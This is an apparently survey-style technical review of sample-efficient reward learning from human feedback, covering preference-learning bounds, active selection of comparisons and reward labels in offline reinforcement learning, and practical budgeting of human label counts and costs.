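Adding information to the return leads to the same kind of bound as dividing by it. If the information ratio is at most Γ and the total information is at most H₀, the regret is at most ΓT/(2λ) + λH₀/2, and the best choice of λ gives √(ΓH₀T) again. For a table of S states and A actions, Qi and colleagues state a bound on the average regret over T episodes of order

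H²√(SAT),

apart from logarithms. To keep the calculation manageable, they group similar environments and let the agent learn only which group it is in.

The person answers a question in every episode, so this approach can only reduce the regret for a given number of answers, not the number of answers. Reducing the average loss per episode to ε takes about H⁴SA/ε² comparisons. With 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, reducing it to 1 point out of a possible 20 takes 64 million comparisons, ignoring constants. Wu and Sun's agent can skip questions, but its guarantee covers the worst case, and the two regret bounds are not directly comparable.

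The bound also doesn't contain the curvature factor κ, which usually makes bounds worse when comparisons are nearly certain. Qi and colleagues instead assume that the agent's beliefs eventually converge to the truth, without specifying how fast. The theorem applies only to sufficiently large T and adds a constant of unspecified size.

A more serious problem with the proof is that its information term includes the reward at each step, which the agent never sees. The proof limits the total information to the initial entropy, but this limit applies only to information the agent receives. The same information from an unseen reward can be counted as new in every episode, so the total could grow without limit. The bound might still be true for comparisons, but the printed argument doesn't establish it.

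Because the grouping is hard to compute, Qi and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each state and action, and the bonus is larger when the plausible environments differ more from their average. The agent can then plan with any standard reinforcement learning method. The stated regret bound has the same order. However, the bonus doesn't account for what the person's answer would reveal, so the agent doesn't choose trajectories for the information gained by comparing them. The paper's main text contains no experiments.

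### A label bound that depends on the problem

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, bound the number of labels an agent needs to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a fixed pool. Each pair consists of two responses from a language model to the same prompt. A person prefers the first response with probability σ(zᵀθ), where z is the difference between the features of the two responses and σ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model.

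To do this, it needs to know only whether zᵀθ is positive or negative. Zhao and Jun therefore compare the uncertainty about each pair with its distance from a tie. Their measure of difficulty is

ρ\* = min over p of max over z of zᵀH(p)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²,

where H(p) is the sum of p(z)·σ′(zᵀθ)·zzᵀ and σ′ is the slope of σ. This has the same form as ψ\*, but the items to classify are also the items to measure, and the slope gives less weight to near-certain comparisons.

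Apart from logarithms, their theorem simplifies to a bound of

Õ(ρ\* + κd²)

labels, where κ is the largest inverse slope among the pairs in the pool. The agent starts with a warm-up that measures all directions evenly. After that it works in rounds, much as RAGE does, and concentrates on pairs whose answer is still unclear. At the end it asks all the questions from these rounds again, because the confidence bound in the proof doesn't allow earlier answers to influence the choice of questions.

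Earlier guarantees for this problem mostly have an error of order d/√T after T labels, however easy the particular pairs are. The new bound is much lower when only a few pairs are close. Suppose there are 20 unrelated pairs, and the better response wins 73% of the time in 19 of them and 52.5% of the time in the last. ρ\* is about 500 if the agent divides its questions optimally, but the same measure rises to about 8,000 if it asks about all pairs equally often, because the easy pairs receive as many questions as the hard one.

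Zhao and Jun also prove that at least (8/κ)·ρ\*·ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels are needed, where κ here is the largest inverse slope that the assumed limit on zᵀθ allows. The main term is therefore nearly optimal when no answer is close to certain, but it can be far too high otherwise. For example, a single pair with a 99.995% preference has a ρ\* of 220, although their general lower bound for settling it is only about three answers.

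The theorem requires too long a warm-up to be a practical guide to how many labels to collect. For 100 pairs, 15 features, preferences of up to 73% and δ = 0.05, the printed formula requires more than six million labels before the first round. In a simulation of this size, Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels. The pool had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and they compared methods by counting the pairs whose estimate was further from a tie than its estimated error. Their method did better than all five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Always asking about the pair closest to a tie did worst, because the hard pairs shared a single unknown direction and this rule kept measuring it while neglecting the others.

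For practical use they propose a simpler greedy rule, which has no general guarantee. The agent asks about the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − (distance of the estimate from a tie).

If one pair has an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 and another 0.3 ± 0.6, the agent asks about the second, because only its interval includes zero. A rule based on width alone would select the first.

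They tested the greedy rule on recorded preferences from the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, training only a linear reward on top of a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward predicted held-out preferences more accurately with this rule than with any of the five alternatives. On another dataset, Nectar, the rule had a clear advantage early on, but choosing the pairs closest to a tie was about as good later.

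Another experiment tested whether the learned rewards pick better responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, the learned reward was used to choose one of eight responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two larger reward models scored the choice. On average, the greedy rule did better than every alternative at three label budgets. But its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

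The goal of classifying every pair is almost the opposite of IDRL's. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, not just identify the best one. Yet near-ties take the most labels, and a mistake on them loses the least reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how much the reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

### Choosing response pairs for language models

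*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which two responses to show a simulated judge. The best was double Thompson sampling. The agent draws a plausible reward function at random and picks the response that scores highest under that function, then repeats this with a new draw to find the second response. The plausible functions come from an epistemic neural network, which represents uncertainty about its own predictions. Double Thompson sampling reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive exploration, which doesn't use uncertainty to choose responses. The queries improved only the reward model, while the language model stayed fixed.

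In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also update the language model as answers arrive. They trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, using a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of a human judge. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched a standard method that used 200,000. They estimate that earlier active methods reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five. Extrapolating from their own results, they project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels.

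Other changes besides the choice of questions contributed to the tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its responses from the original model before any training, while the new method updated both models after every 64 answers. The new method also added a small positive number to each training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance that earlier online methods suffered. Comparing the new method with the same paper's online method that picks two of 16 responses at random isolates the effect of choosing questions.

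Frequent updates would also be harder to arrange with people, who would have to answer about 300 batches in sequence. A simulated judge also doesn't reproduce the difficulty people have in understanding some questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that choosing questions only for their informativeness can lead to ones that people struggle to answer, such as comparing a very bad trajectory with an irrelevant one.

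Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why updating the model can save labels without deliberately choosing questions. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The number of labels needed depends on coverage, a factor C that is large when the sampled responses rarely vary in the ways that matter for the target model. In their setting, C can be as large as e^(2R), where R limits how far the weights of the original and target models can differ. For R = 3, this is about 400.

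If all responses come from the original model, reaching an error of ε can take on the order of C/ε² comparisons. If the model instead generates new responses after each round of training, its coverage improves as it gets closer to the target, and Kim and colleagues give a total of order C·ln(1/ε) comparisons. That rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because the two-hypothesis argument shows that any learner needs on the order of 1/ε² noisy answers. Generating new responses still saves comparisons because the factor of C no longer applies to all of them.

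In their experiments, DPO with fresh responses outperformed DPO with a fixed set. This is consistent with the SE-POPO experiments, where deliberate exploration gave only a small benefit over a method that also updated its model between rounds but did not explore deliberately. Careful selection should help most when the original model covers the target badly. Kim and colleagues design a sampler for that case, which uses the features to choose informative pairs before training starts. In theory, it converges in two rounds, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C.

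## Choosing which rewards to label in a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from recorded behaviour alone. Suppose the dataset contains many transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, but no rewards, and a person has time to label only B transitions. The agent has to choose the B transitions whose labels lead to the best policy. Kong and Yang have a variant for fixed datasets, but there the guarantee determines the number of questions, whereas here the budget is set in advance.

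### Filling in the missing rewards

Offline algorithms need a reward for every transition, including the unlabeled ones. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets every missing reward to zero, or to the lowest reward possible in the task. The method trains no reward model, so each label determines the reward of only its own transition.

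Zero-filling, which sets every missing reward to zero, works surprisingly often. If a random tenth of the transitions have labels, zero-filling divides the average reward of every state and action by ten, which doesn't change which policy is best. The unlabelled transitions still show how the environment responds to actions. In a maze task with 10,000 labelled expert transitions, adding a large unlabelled dataset with zero rewards raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7. Using predictions from an ordinary reward model instead of zeros gave a score of 0. Yu and colleagues suspect that the model generalized poorly from so few labels, and point out that planning steers the policy toward states whose reward the model overestimates.

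Zero-filling can fail when the labelled and unlabelled transitions come from different behaviour. In one test with a simulated one-legged robot, 10,000 labelled transitions came from a mediocre policy and a million unlabelled ones from random movement. Adding the unlabelled data lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the labels and fit a linear reward model to them. Their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), subtracts an error bar from every prediction:

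r̃(s,a) = max{φ(s,a)ᵀθ̂ − αw(s,a), 0}.

Here w is the uncertainty width, computed from the design matrix of the labelled transitions, and α sets the confidence level. If true rewards are never negative, then with high probability the pessimistic reward never exceeds the true one. After three cherry ratings, the food robot predicted 0.12 for the apple, with a width of 0.72, so the apple's pessimistic reward is zero for any α above about 0.17. With very few labels, PDS therefore reduces to zero-filling. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the same about a version of PDS that uses a kernel instead of a fixed list of features.

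For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee for PDS limits the policy's loss to the order of

√(d³/(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁))/(1−γ)² + √(d²/(N₀C₀))/(1−γ),

apart from logarithms. N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers what the optimal policy does. More unlabelled transitions reduce only the first term. With an unlimited supply, the agent knows the environment perfectly and still has to learn the reward, as in a linear bandit.

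On a simulated two-legged walker, with 50,000 labelled transitions from random movement and 100,000 unlabelled expert transitions, PDS scored 101.4 and zero-filling scored 0.4. Zero-filling did badly because it gave the expert transitions a reward of zero. When the labelled transitions came from an expert and the unlabelled ones from random movement, zero-filling still did worse than PDS on the walker, but it did better on a one-legged robot, 53.3 to 42.7.

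### Choosing states without a reward model

Both methods take the set of labelled transitions as given. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) study how to choose that set, a problem they call reinforcement learning from limited feedback. The agent picks B states, and every recorded transition from those states receives its true reward. All other rewards are set to zero, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, produces a policy. The agent doesn't train a reward model on the labels, so labelling one state gives no information about the rewards in any other.

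There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 25 of 50 states to label, so testing them all at 2,000 a minute would take about 120,000 years. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the state that most improves the resulting policy, needs at most 1,250 tests and came close to the best selection in small environments. But each test measures a policy's true return, so someone has to judge the behavior of many whole policies to save labels on single states.

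Simple rules that need no such tests gave mixed results. In an environment with two rooms joined by a doorway, labelling half the states at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1. Favouring states that appear often in the data gave 0.2, because the dataset contains few visits to the crucial doorway. On a grid with a cliff, random selection was the worst rule. With 30% of states labelled, its average return was −1,275, compared with −93 for a rule that favours states the current policy visits.

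The best selections contained states on the best paths and nearby states from which the agent can return to those paths. They also included traps early on, since an unlabelled trap has a reward of zero and so looks harmless.

Zhang and colleagues combine the choice of labels with the reward model from PDS. Their method is called Successor-Guided Uncertainty Reduction (SURE).

| Method | Who chooses what to label | Reward for unlabelled transitions | Do labels train a reward model? |
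|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | Given in advance | Zero | No |
| PDS | Given in advance | Pessimistic prediction | Yes |
| Limited feedback (Chaudhari and colleagues) | The agent | Zero | No |
| SURE | The agent | Pessimistic prediction | Yes |

### A bound that separates the data from the labels

Zhang and colleagues assume a linear MDP whose reward is linear in the same d features. With probability at least 1−2δ, the loss of the final policy is at most

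Γ + (2α/(1−γ)) · √(average of w² over the optimal policy's visits),

where the average gives later visits less weight, in line with the discount factor. Γ depends on the recorded transitions and not on the labels, so no label can reduce it.

The proof splits the loss into the same three differences as the earlier bound for planning with a fitted reward. A pessimistic reward never overestimates, so it can't make the agent's own policy look better than it is. It can make the optimal policy look worse, by at most 2αw at each state the optimal policy visits, which leads to the square-root term. Uncertainty at states the optimal policy doesn't visit has no effect on the bound.

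One step in the derivation of Γ is informal. The planning error depends on which states the best policy for the pessimistic reward would visit, and these can change with every label. Zhang and colleagues replace this error with the largest uncertainty about transitions in the dataset, arguing that pessimism keeps the policy close to the data. The gap looks fixable, because the standard analysis of pessimistic planning bounds the loss relative to any policy, including the optimal policy under the true reward.

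### The exact gain from one more label

The agent should therefore choose labels that reduce the average squared width over the optimal policy's visits. Labelling an item with features φ reduces this average by exactly

(average of (φᵀΣ⁻¹x)² over the visited items) / (1 + φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

where x stands for the features of a visited item and Σ is the design matrix. The gain is large if the new item shares poorly measured features with the items that matter. IDRL's formula for the reduction in variance has the same form, but it concerns the difference in return between two candidate policies.

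Suppose λ = 1, the food robot has rated the cherry once, and the optimal policy visits the cherry and the corn equally often. The average squared width over these visits is 0.75. A bitter food, which has its own feature, lies far from the route.

| Next food to rate | Width | Reduction in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Apple | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Corn | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Bitter food | 1.00 | 0 |

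A rule based on width alone could pick either the corn or the bitter food. The apple isn't on the route, but rating it helps because it shares features with both foods that are.

### Successor features as a stand-in

The agent can't calculate this gain, because the optimal policy's visits depend on the rewards it is trying to learn. SURE estimates them with successor features, a concept from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The successor features of a state-action pair under policy π are the expected discounted sum of the features that the agent collects from there on:

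ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

If the food robot collects the cherry now and the corn two steps later, and γ = 0.9, its successor features are (1, 0.81). Their dot product with the reward weights (0.2, 1) is the discounted return, 1.01. Successor features describe where a policy leads but not how rewarding those places are, so the agent can estimate them from transitions without reward labels. Barreto and colleagues use them to evaluate old policies on new tasks without relearning how the environment works.

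SURE starts with a small random set of labels, 64 in most of the experiments, and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent fits the pessimistic reward to all labels so far and uses an offline algorithm to compute a policy and the value of each recorded action.
2. It takes the transitions with the highest values as targets. The number of targets ranges from 5 to 64, depending on the task.
3. For every unlabelled transition, it multiplies the successor features under the current policy by the features of each target and averages the results. A high average means that the policy tends to lead from this transition to places that resemble the targets.
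4. It converts these averages into a probability distribution, treating negative ones as zero. It then forms a mixture ρ, with 90% of the weight on this distribution and 10% on the distribution of the unlabelled data.
5. It requests labels for the 64 transitions with the highest score ρ·w²/(1+w²).

The score is high for transitions that are both uncertain and likely to lead to high value. But ρ only roughly approximates the optimal policy's visits. A transition can lead to the goal without lying on any route from the start, so the agent may query transitions that the optimal policy never reaches. The targets also depend on the current reward model, which is poor at first. The 10% share keeps some weight on the rest of the data in case the targets are wrong.

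The score also ignores what rating one item reveals about others. If ρ matched the optimal route in the food example exactly, the apple would score zero, although rating it would reduce the average squared width from 0.75 to 0.60. Zhang and colleagues use the score instead of the exact gain to save computation, but the saving is small. For n candidates and d features, the score takes on the order of nd² operations and the exact gain takes on the order of d³ + nd². With 4,096 candidates and 8 features, the extra d³ term is only 512, compared with 262,144 for nd².

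### How quickly the error falls

Zhang and colleagues prove a rate for an agent that always picks the item with the largest exact gain, measured against a fixed reference distribution. Let F be the average squared width under this distribution, and let r ≤ d be the distribution's effective dimension, the number of independent feature directions it contains. They assume that λ ≥ 1 and that features have length at most 1, so every width is at most 1 and the denominator of the gain is at most 2.

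The best item reduces F by at least as much as an item drawn from the reference distribution does on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average reduction is at least F²/(2r). Writing F_b for the value after b labels,

F_b − F_{b+1} ≥ F_b²/(2r).

Dividing by F_b·F_{b+1}, and using the fact that F never rises, gives

1/F_{b+1} − 1/F_b ≥ 1/(2r).

Each label thus adds at least 1/(2r) to 1/F. After B labels, 1/F is at least B/(2r), and therefore

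F_B ≤ 2r/B.

The loss depends on the square root of F, so the part that labels can reduce falls like 1/√B, apart from slow growth in α. Halving that part takes about four times as many labels.

To apply this to the optimal policy, the theorem needs a constant C for the mismatch in coverage. C is the smallest number, at least 1, such that in every feature direction the optimal policy's average squared feature is at most C times that of the reference distribution. The bound on the loss is then

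Γ + (2α/(1−γ)) · √(2Cr/B).

If the optimal policy makes half its visits to the corn and half to the cherry, but the reference distribution puts 5% of its weight on the corn and 95% on the cherry, C is 10 and the agent needs about ten times as many labels for the same guarantee. If the reference distribution omits a direction that the optimal policy uses, C is infinite. SURE always gives the data distribution 10% of the weight in its reference distribution, so its C is at most ten times that of the data distribution.

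The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of labels. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. With r = d = 20, C = 1, δ = 0.05, ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both λ and the maximum length of the weight vector equal to 1, the second term still allows a loss of 81 after 16,000 labels. Reducing it to 10 takes about 1.4 million labels.

### What the theorem does not cover

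The rate applies to a fixed reference distribution ρ, but SURE recomputes ρ after every batch. A label that greatly reduces uncertainty under one distribution may do little under the next, so the proof no longer holds. SURE also uses an approximate score instead of the exact gain, and it selects 64 transitions at once without accounting for overlap between them. No theorem bounds the number of labels SURE needs.

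Even for a fixed distribution, the printed proof has a gap. It compares the best unlabelled item with the average over the whole reference distribution, which may include items that already have labels. Suppose the dataset contains the corn only once, every other item is a cherry, and the optimal policy visits only the corn. One rating reduces the corn's squared width to ½, and further cherry ratings don't reduce it further. With all the reference weight on the corn, r is 1, so the theorem's bound after ten labels is 0.2, which is below the actual value of ½. The gap matters little if the dataset is large and has many similar transitions, or if the agent can request independent ratings of the same item.

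Drawing items at random from the same reference distribution gives the same 1/√B rate, up to logarithms, so the theorem also doesn't show that the greedy choice saves labels. In this analysis, a good selection rule helps by using a reference distribution with a smaller C or r, and Zhang and colleagues don't prove that successor features provide one.

### Experiments with small label budgets

The first test used artificial linear MDPs with 8 known features and 4,096 transitions. With 48 states, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achievable with all the labels, while random selection needed 132. A rule that used the exact gain needed the same number as SURE. However, every count in these results is 4 plus a power of two, which suggests that the tested budgets were too far apart to reveal small differences between SURE and the exact rule.

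The other tests covered a two-room environment, two larger mazes and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent had to learn the features in these tasks. After selecting labels, every method used the same pessimistic reward and the same offline learner, implicit Q-learning. The alternatives included IDRL, adapted to estimate returns from the fixed dataset, and two versions of SURE, one using only ρ and the other using only the uncertainty.

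| Task and target | SURE | IDRL | ρ only | Uncertainty only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 80% | 1,000 | 2,200 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Medium maze, 95% | 4,000 | 6,400 | 29,000 | 39,000 | 45,000 |
| Large maze, 80% | 2,400 | 16,000 | 6,400 | 85,000 | 95,000 |
| Large maze, 95% | 6,000 | 26,000 | 100,000 | 112,000 | 115,000 |
| HalfCheetah, 80% | 600 | 4,400 | 640 | 620 | 720 |
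| HalfCheetah, 95% | 1,400 | 12,400 | 8,200 | 5,000 | 14,100 |

*Approximate labels needed to reach 80% or 95% of the return with full feedback, converted from percentages of datasets with 2 million, 4 million and 200,000 transitions. Averages over 50 runs.*

SURE needed the fewest labels in every row, but sometimes by a small margin. For the 80% target on HalfCheetah, uncertainty alone took about 20 more labels, which is less than one batch of 64, and random selection took about 120 more. In the medium maze, ρ alone did nearly as well as SURE at first but then fell far behind. The guided rule of Chaudhari and colleagues, which favours states one step before a high-value one, needed about as many labels as random selection to reach 95% in the large maze and on HalfCheetah.

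SURE also needed fewer labels than random selection in the medium maze and on HalfCheetah when CQL or TD3+BC replaced implicit Q-learning as the offline learner. Random selection needed 4.4 to 13.7 times as many labels as SURE to reach 90% of the full-feedback return. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare SURE with IDRL or the simpler rules using these two learners.

In the large maze, SURE reached 90% with about 30 times fewer labels than random selection, but it used about 20 times as much computation. The labeling also can't be done in one sitting, because the 4,000 labels for the medium maze correspond to about 60 batches and the agent has to retrain before each one.

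The labels in these tests were exact rewards from the simulators, so there were no human errors to average out. The mazes also reward the agent only for reaching a goal, and a person could probably point out that goal directly instead of rating thousands of recorded transitions.

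## What the bounds imply for a human supervision budget

Someone buying expert answers needs to know how many to buy. The theorems mainly describe how that number changes with the task, and a small pilot can provide an initial estimate.

### One task, many totals

The table assumes a task with H = 10 steps, d = 10 features and a target accuracy of ε = 0.1. The judges have a noise margin of Δ = 0.3. The total rewards of two trajectories differ by at most R = 1, so the curvature factor κ is 5.1. The table also sets all constants in the bounds to one and ignores logarithms.

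| Type of answer and method | Bound | Labels | If ε halves | If d doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels after exploration | Hd²/Δ² | 11,000 | ×1 | ×4 |
| Numerical ratings, one-step problem | d²/ε² | 10,000 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Numerical ratings, fixed dataset | H²d²/ε² | 1 million | ×4 | ×4 |
| Comparisons, REGIME, short form | κ²d²/ε² | 260,000 | ×4 | ×4 |
| Comparisons, REGIME, with the horizon | κ²H⁵d²/ε² | 26 billion | ×4 | ×4 |
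| Comparisons, randomly sampled rewards | κd³/ε² | 510,000 | ×4 | ×8 |
| Comparisons with low regret, published bound | γ⁴d⁵/ε² | 370 million | ×4 | ×32 |
| Comparisons with low regret, sharper count | γ²d³/ε² | 610,000 | ×4 | ×8 |

*Feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and γ² = κ + 1. In the last two rows, ε is the average loss per round from skipped questions.*

The good-or-bad bound comes from Kong and Yang, REGIME from Zhan and colleagues, and the low-regret method from Wu and Sun. The number of labels in the fixed-dataset row comes from solving Zhang and colleagues' bound, assuming that the data cover the optimal policy well. IDRL has no row because nobody has proved a bound for it.

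These totals don't predict how many labels a real run will need. The two REGIME rows describe the same algorithm, but their totals differ by a factor of 100,000. The two low-regret rows differ by a factor of about 600 solely because of the proof. Actual runs have needed far fewer labels. In Kong and Yang's simulations, about 150 labels were enough where the formula gives 20,000.

The ratios are more useful because the unknown constant cancels. Halving the allowed error takes four times as many labels, except for good-or-bad labels with a fixed margin. Lower bounds give the same factor, so a planner can rely on it. The effect of d is less certain because the exponents 3 and 5 appear only in upper bounds. For a linear model with good-or-bad labels, a number of labels proportional to d is enough, while some one-step problems require on the order of d². It is therefore reasonable to budget two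 to four times as many labels when the number of features doubles.

Less reliable judges increase the number of queries needed in every setting. Halving the noise margin, or doubling the standard deviation of numerical ratings, quadruples that number. For comparisons, the formulas also depend strongly on R, and raising it from 1 to 5 multiplies κ by 30 and κ² by 870. A planner can avoid much of this increase by asking people to compare trajectories of similar quality.

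### Counts and prices in practice

Past projects give a better idea of scale than the table. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. InstructGPT, a 2022 language model trained to follow instructions, used about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, according to Wu and Sun. In a 2026 robot study, described below, people answered 10 questions per task, but the robot already knew which few features mattered and had learned some of their weights from demonstrations.

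Some answers are less usable than others, so a budget for comparisons should allow for ties, or the questions should avoid them. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. Ties made up 31% of the votes. Removing them, along with pairs of models that had fewer than 100 decisive votes, left 15,001 votes, about a quarter of the total.

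Time per answer can matter more than the choice of algorithm. At four seconds each, 11,000 answers take 12 hours. Sun and colleagues had people check computer-use runs, which took an average of 47 minutes each. At that rate, 11,000 answers take about 8,700 hours. If an expert costs $50 an hour, one answer costs about 6 cents at four seconds and $39 at 47 minutes.

### Starting with a pilot

A pilot can replace the unknown constants with measurements:

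1. Draw a few hundred questions at random and set some aside as a test set. Questions chosen by an active rule are unsuitable for testing because they over-represent difficult or unusual cases.
2. Give some of the questions to two people independently. If each is right with probability ½ + Δ, they agree with probability ½ + 2Δ², so the margin is √((agreement − ½)/2). Agreement of 68% gives Δ = 0.3.
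3. Train reward models on random subsets of different sizes, record their errors on the test set, and extrapolate.
4. Buy the next batch, repeat the calculation, and stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer justifies its price.

If two judges each answer the same 200 questions and agree on 68% of them, the margin Δ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.35. The label count depends on 1/Δ², so the largest budget in this range is about twice the smallest. The estimate is also an average over questions, whereas Kong and Yang's theorem requires the margin of the most doubtful question. The formula also overstates the judges' reliability when they share a mistake, because it counts their agreement as evidence that they are right.

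For the learning curve, suppose reward models trained on 100, 400 and 1,600 labels disagree with the judges on 40%, 30% and 25% of the test questions. These numbers fit

error = 20% + 200%/√n.

The formula predicts an error rate of 22.5% after 6,400 labels, and reaching 21% would take 40,000. With 500 test questions, each measured error rate is uncertain by about two percentage points, so the curve is precise enough to plan the next batch of labels but not to set the final total.

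The remaining 20% may come from the judges' mistakes rather than from the model. If the judges are right 80% of the time, their answers contradict even a perfect reward function on 20% of the questions. If the curve levelled off at 27%, the other 7 points would have to come from somewhere else, such as a missing feature.

Prediction error is only a proxy for the quality of the policy, so the planner should also train a policy from each subset and have people compare the results without knowing which is which. If people rarely prefer the policy trained on 1,600 labels to the one trained on 400, more labels of the same kind will probably change little.

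### When to stop

A stopping rule can use the candidate policies from IDRL. Suppose the agent currently prefers one policy to its closest rival by an estimated return of m, and the uncertainty in this difference has standard deviation s. If the difference is normally distributed, the expected loss from choosing now instead of first learning the truth is

s·φ(m/s) − m·(1 − Φ(m/s)),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No further questions about these two policies can be worth more than this.

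| Estimated lead m | Uncertainty s | Expected loss | Value at $10,000 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.198 | $1,980 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.042 | $420 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 | $21 |

Here a point of return is worth $10,000 over the policy's lifetime. Once s falls to 0.25, even perfect answers are worth at most $21, so a batch that costs $100 isn't worth buying.

The agent should draw new candidates before it applies the rule, because the expected loss looks like zero if the old candidates all happen to be the same policy.

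### One large batch or several rounds

With either Kong and Yang's rule or REGIME, people can answer all the queries in one batch. Zhan and colleagues point out that developers can then tune the rest of the system without keeping experts available, and that methods needing an expert throughout training have proved impractical on some robots. However, early answers in a single batch can't guide later questions. Fiez and colleagues showed that on some problems with d features, any plan fixed in advance needs about d times as many queries as an adaptive one.

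Suppose adaptive selection would reduce the number of answers needed from 4,000 to 1,000, with five judges and two minutes per answer. It uses 10 rounds, and the agent needs a working day to retrain after each.

| | One batch | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent answering | 133 hours | 33 hours |
| Working days until the policy is ready | about 4 | about 11 |
| Paid time if judges wait during retraining between rounds | 133 hours | 393 hours |

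The adaptive plan is cheaper only if the judges can do other work between rounds. If the planner has to reserve their time, the single batch costs a third as much and finishes a week earlier.

A compromise is to double the batch size each time, for example 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 answers, which takes only four rounds. If the first batch isn't enough, the planner collects at most about three times as many answers as needed. For small linear reward models, retraining is fast enough that the agent can update after every answer, as it did in the robot study with 10 questions per task.

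### What several tasks can share

Tasks in the same environment can share exploration data. If the data must serve every possible reward function, Ridel and Cohen's lower bound is on the order of 4 billion episodes for 100 states, 4 actions and the values of H and ε used above. The bound holds even for an agent that may fail half the time, and it does not grow with the number of tasks.

Each task still needs its own labels. By Kong and Yang's formula, one task takes 11,000 labels and ten take 110,000. The judges can save some viewing time because REGIME picks its trajectory pairs without using reward information. A person who has watched two trajectories can therefore say which is safer and which is faster before moving on to the next pair.

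When an agent instead has to do one task in several environments, it must learn how each environment works, but every label describes the same reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because some features may never vary between the trajectories possible there. For example, if every route in a building crosses the same amount of carpet, comparing routes can't reveal whether the person minds robots on the carpet.

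The algorithm therefore chooses environments before it chooses feedback. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints on the reward until the selected environments cover all the constraints, then selects feedback in the same way. In a set of 50 small grid worlds, it needed demonstrations in only 4.3 environments on average and achieved zero regret on 10 grids it had not used. This is a best case, because the teacher knew the true reward and never made mistakes.

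### When a costly selection rule pays for itself

A rule that chooses better questions may use more computation. In the neural-network experiments of Lindner and colleagues, IDRL took about 80 hours on one GPU (a processor used for training neural networks), compared with about 20 hours for the simpler rules, because it trained three additional policies. IDRL therefore pays for itself if

(labels saved) × (price per label) > 60 × (price per GPU-hour).

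At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computation costs $120.

| Time per answer | Judge's hourly pay | Price per label | Labels IDRL must save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | $15 | $0.017 | 7,200 |
| 2 minutes | $60 | $2 | 60 |
| 47 minutes | $60 | $47 | 3 |

Each run used 1,400 comparisons, so if each answer takes four seconds, IDRL couldn't recover its cost even if it eliminated all of them. If each answer takes two minutes, IDRL would have to eliminate about 4% of the comparisons to break even. That saving isn't guaranteed, because IDRL did worse than random selection on a few of the eight tasks. IDRL also delays the result by two and a half days unless the extra policies train in parallel.

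Updating the candidate policies less often may save time while keeping most of the benefit. In the corridor task with the Swimmer robot, regret after 20 ratings was 2.4 with 20 updates and 2.8 with four, a difference within the margin of error. Runs with 20 updates took about 40 hours and runs with one update took about 20, so runs with four should take roughly 23. For the Ant robot, the same reduction from 20 updates to four raised the regret from 2.2 to 5, so the best frequency depends on the task.

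### Noise averages out and shared bias does not

Suppose each rating equals the true reward plus an error that all judges share, b, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The mean squared error of the average of n ratings is

b² + σ²/n.

The average of n ratings of the same question has a mean squared error of b² + σ²/n, where b is the bias the judges share and σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. More ratings reduce only the second term. If the judges all underrate cautious driving by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the two terms are equal at n = 25, and the typical error is 0.14. With 2,500 ratings it is still 0.10. Beyond about σ²/b² ratings of the same question, the money is better spent on finding the bias. A hundred ratings from more careful judges would measure it to within about 0.05, if those judges don't share it.

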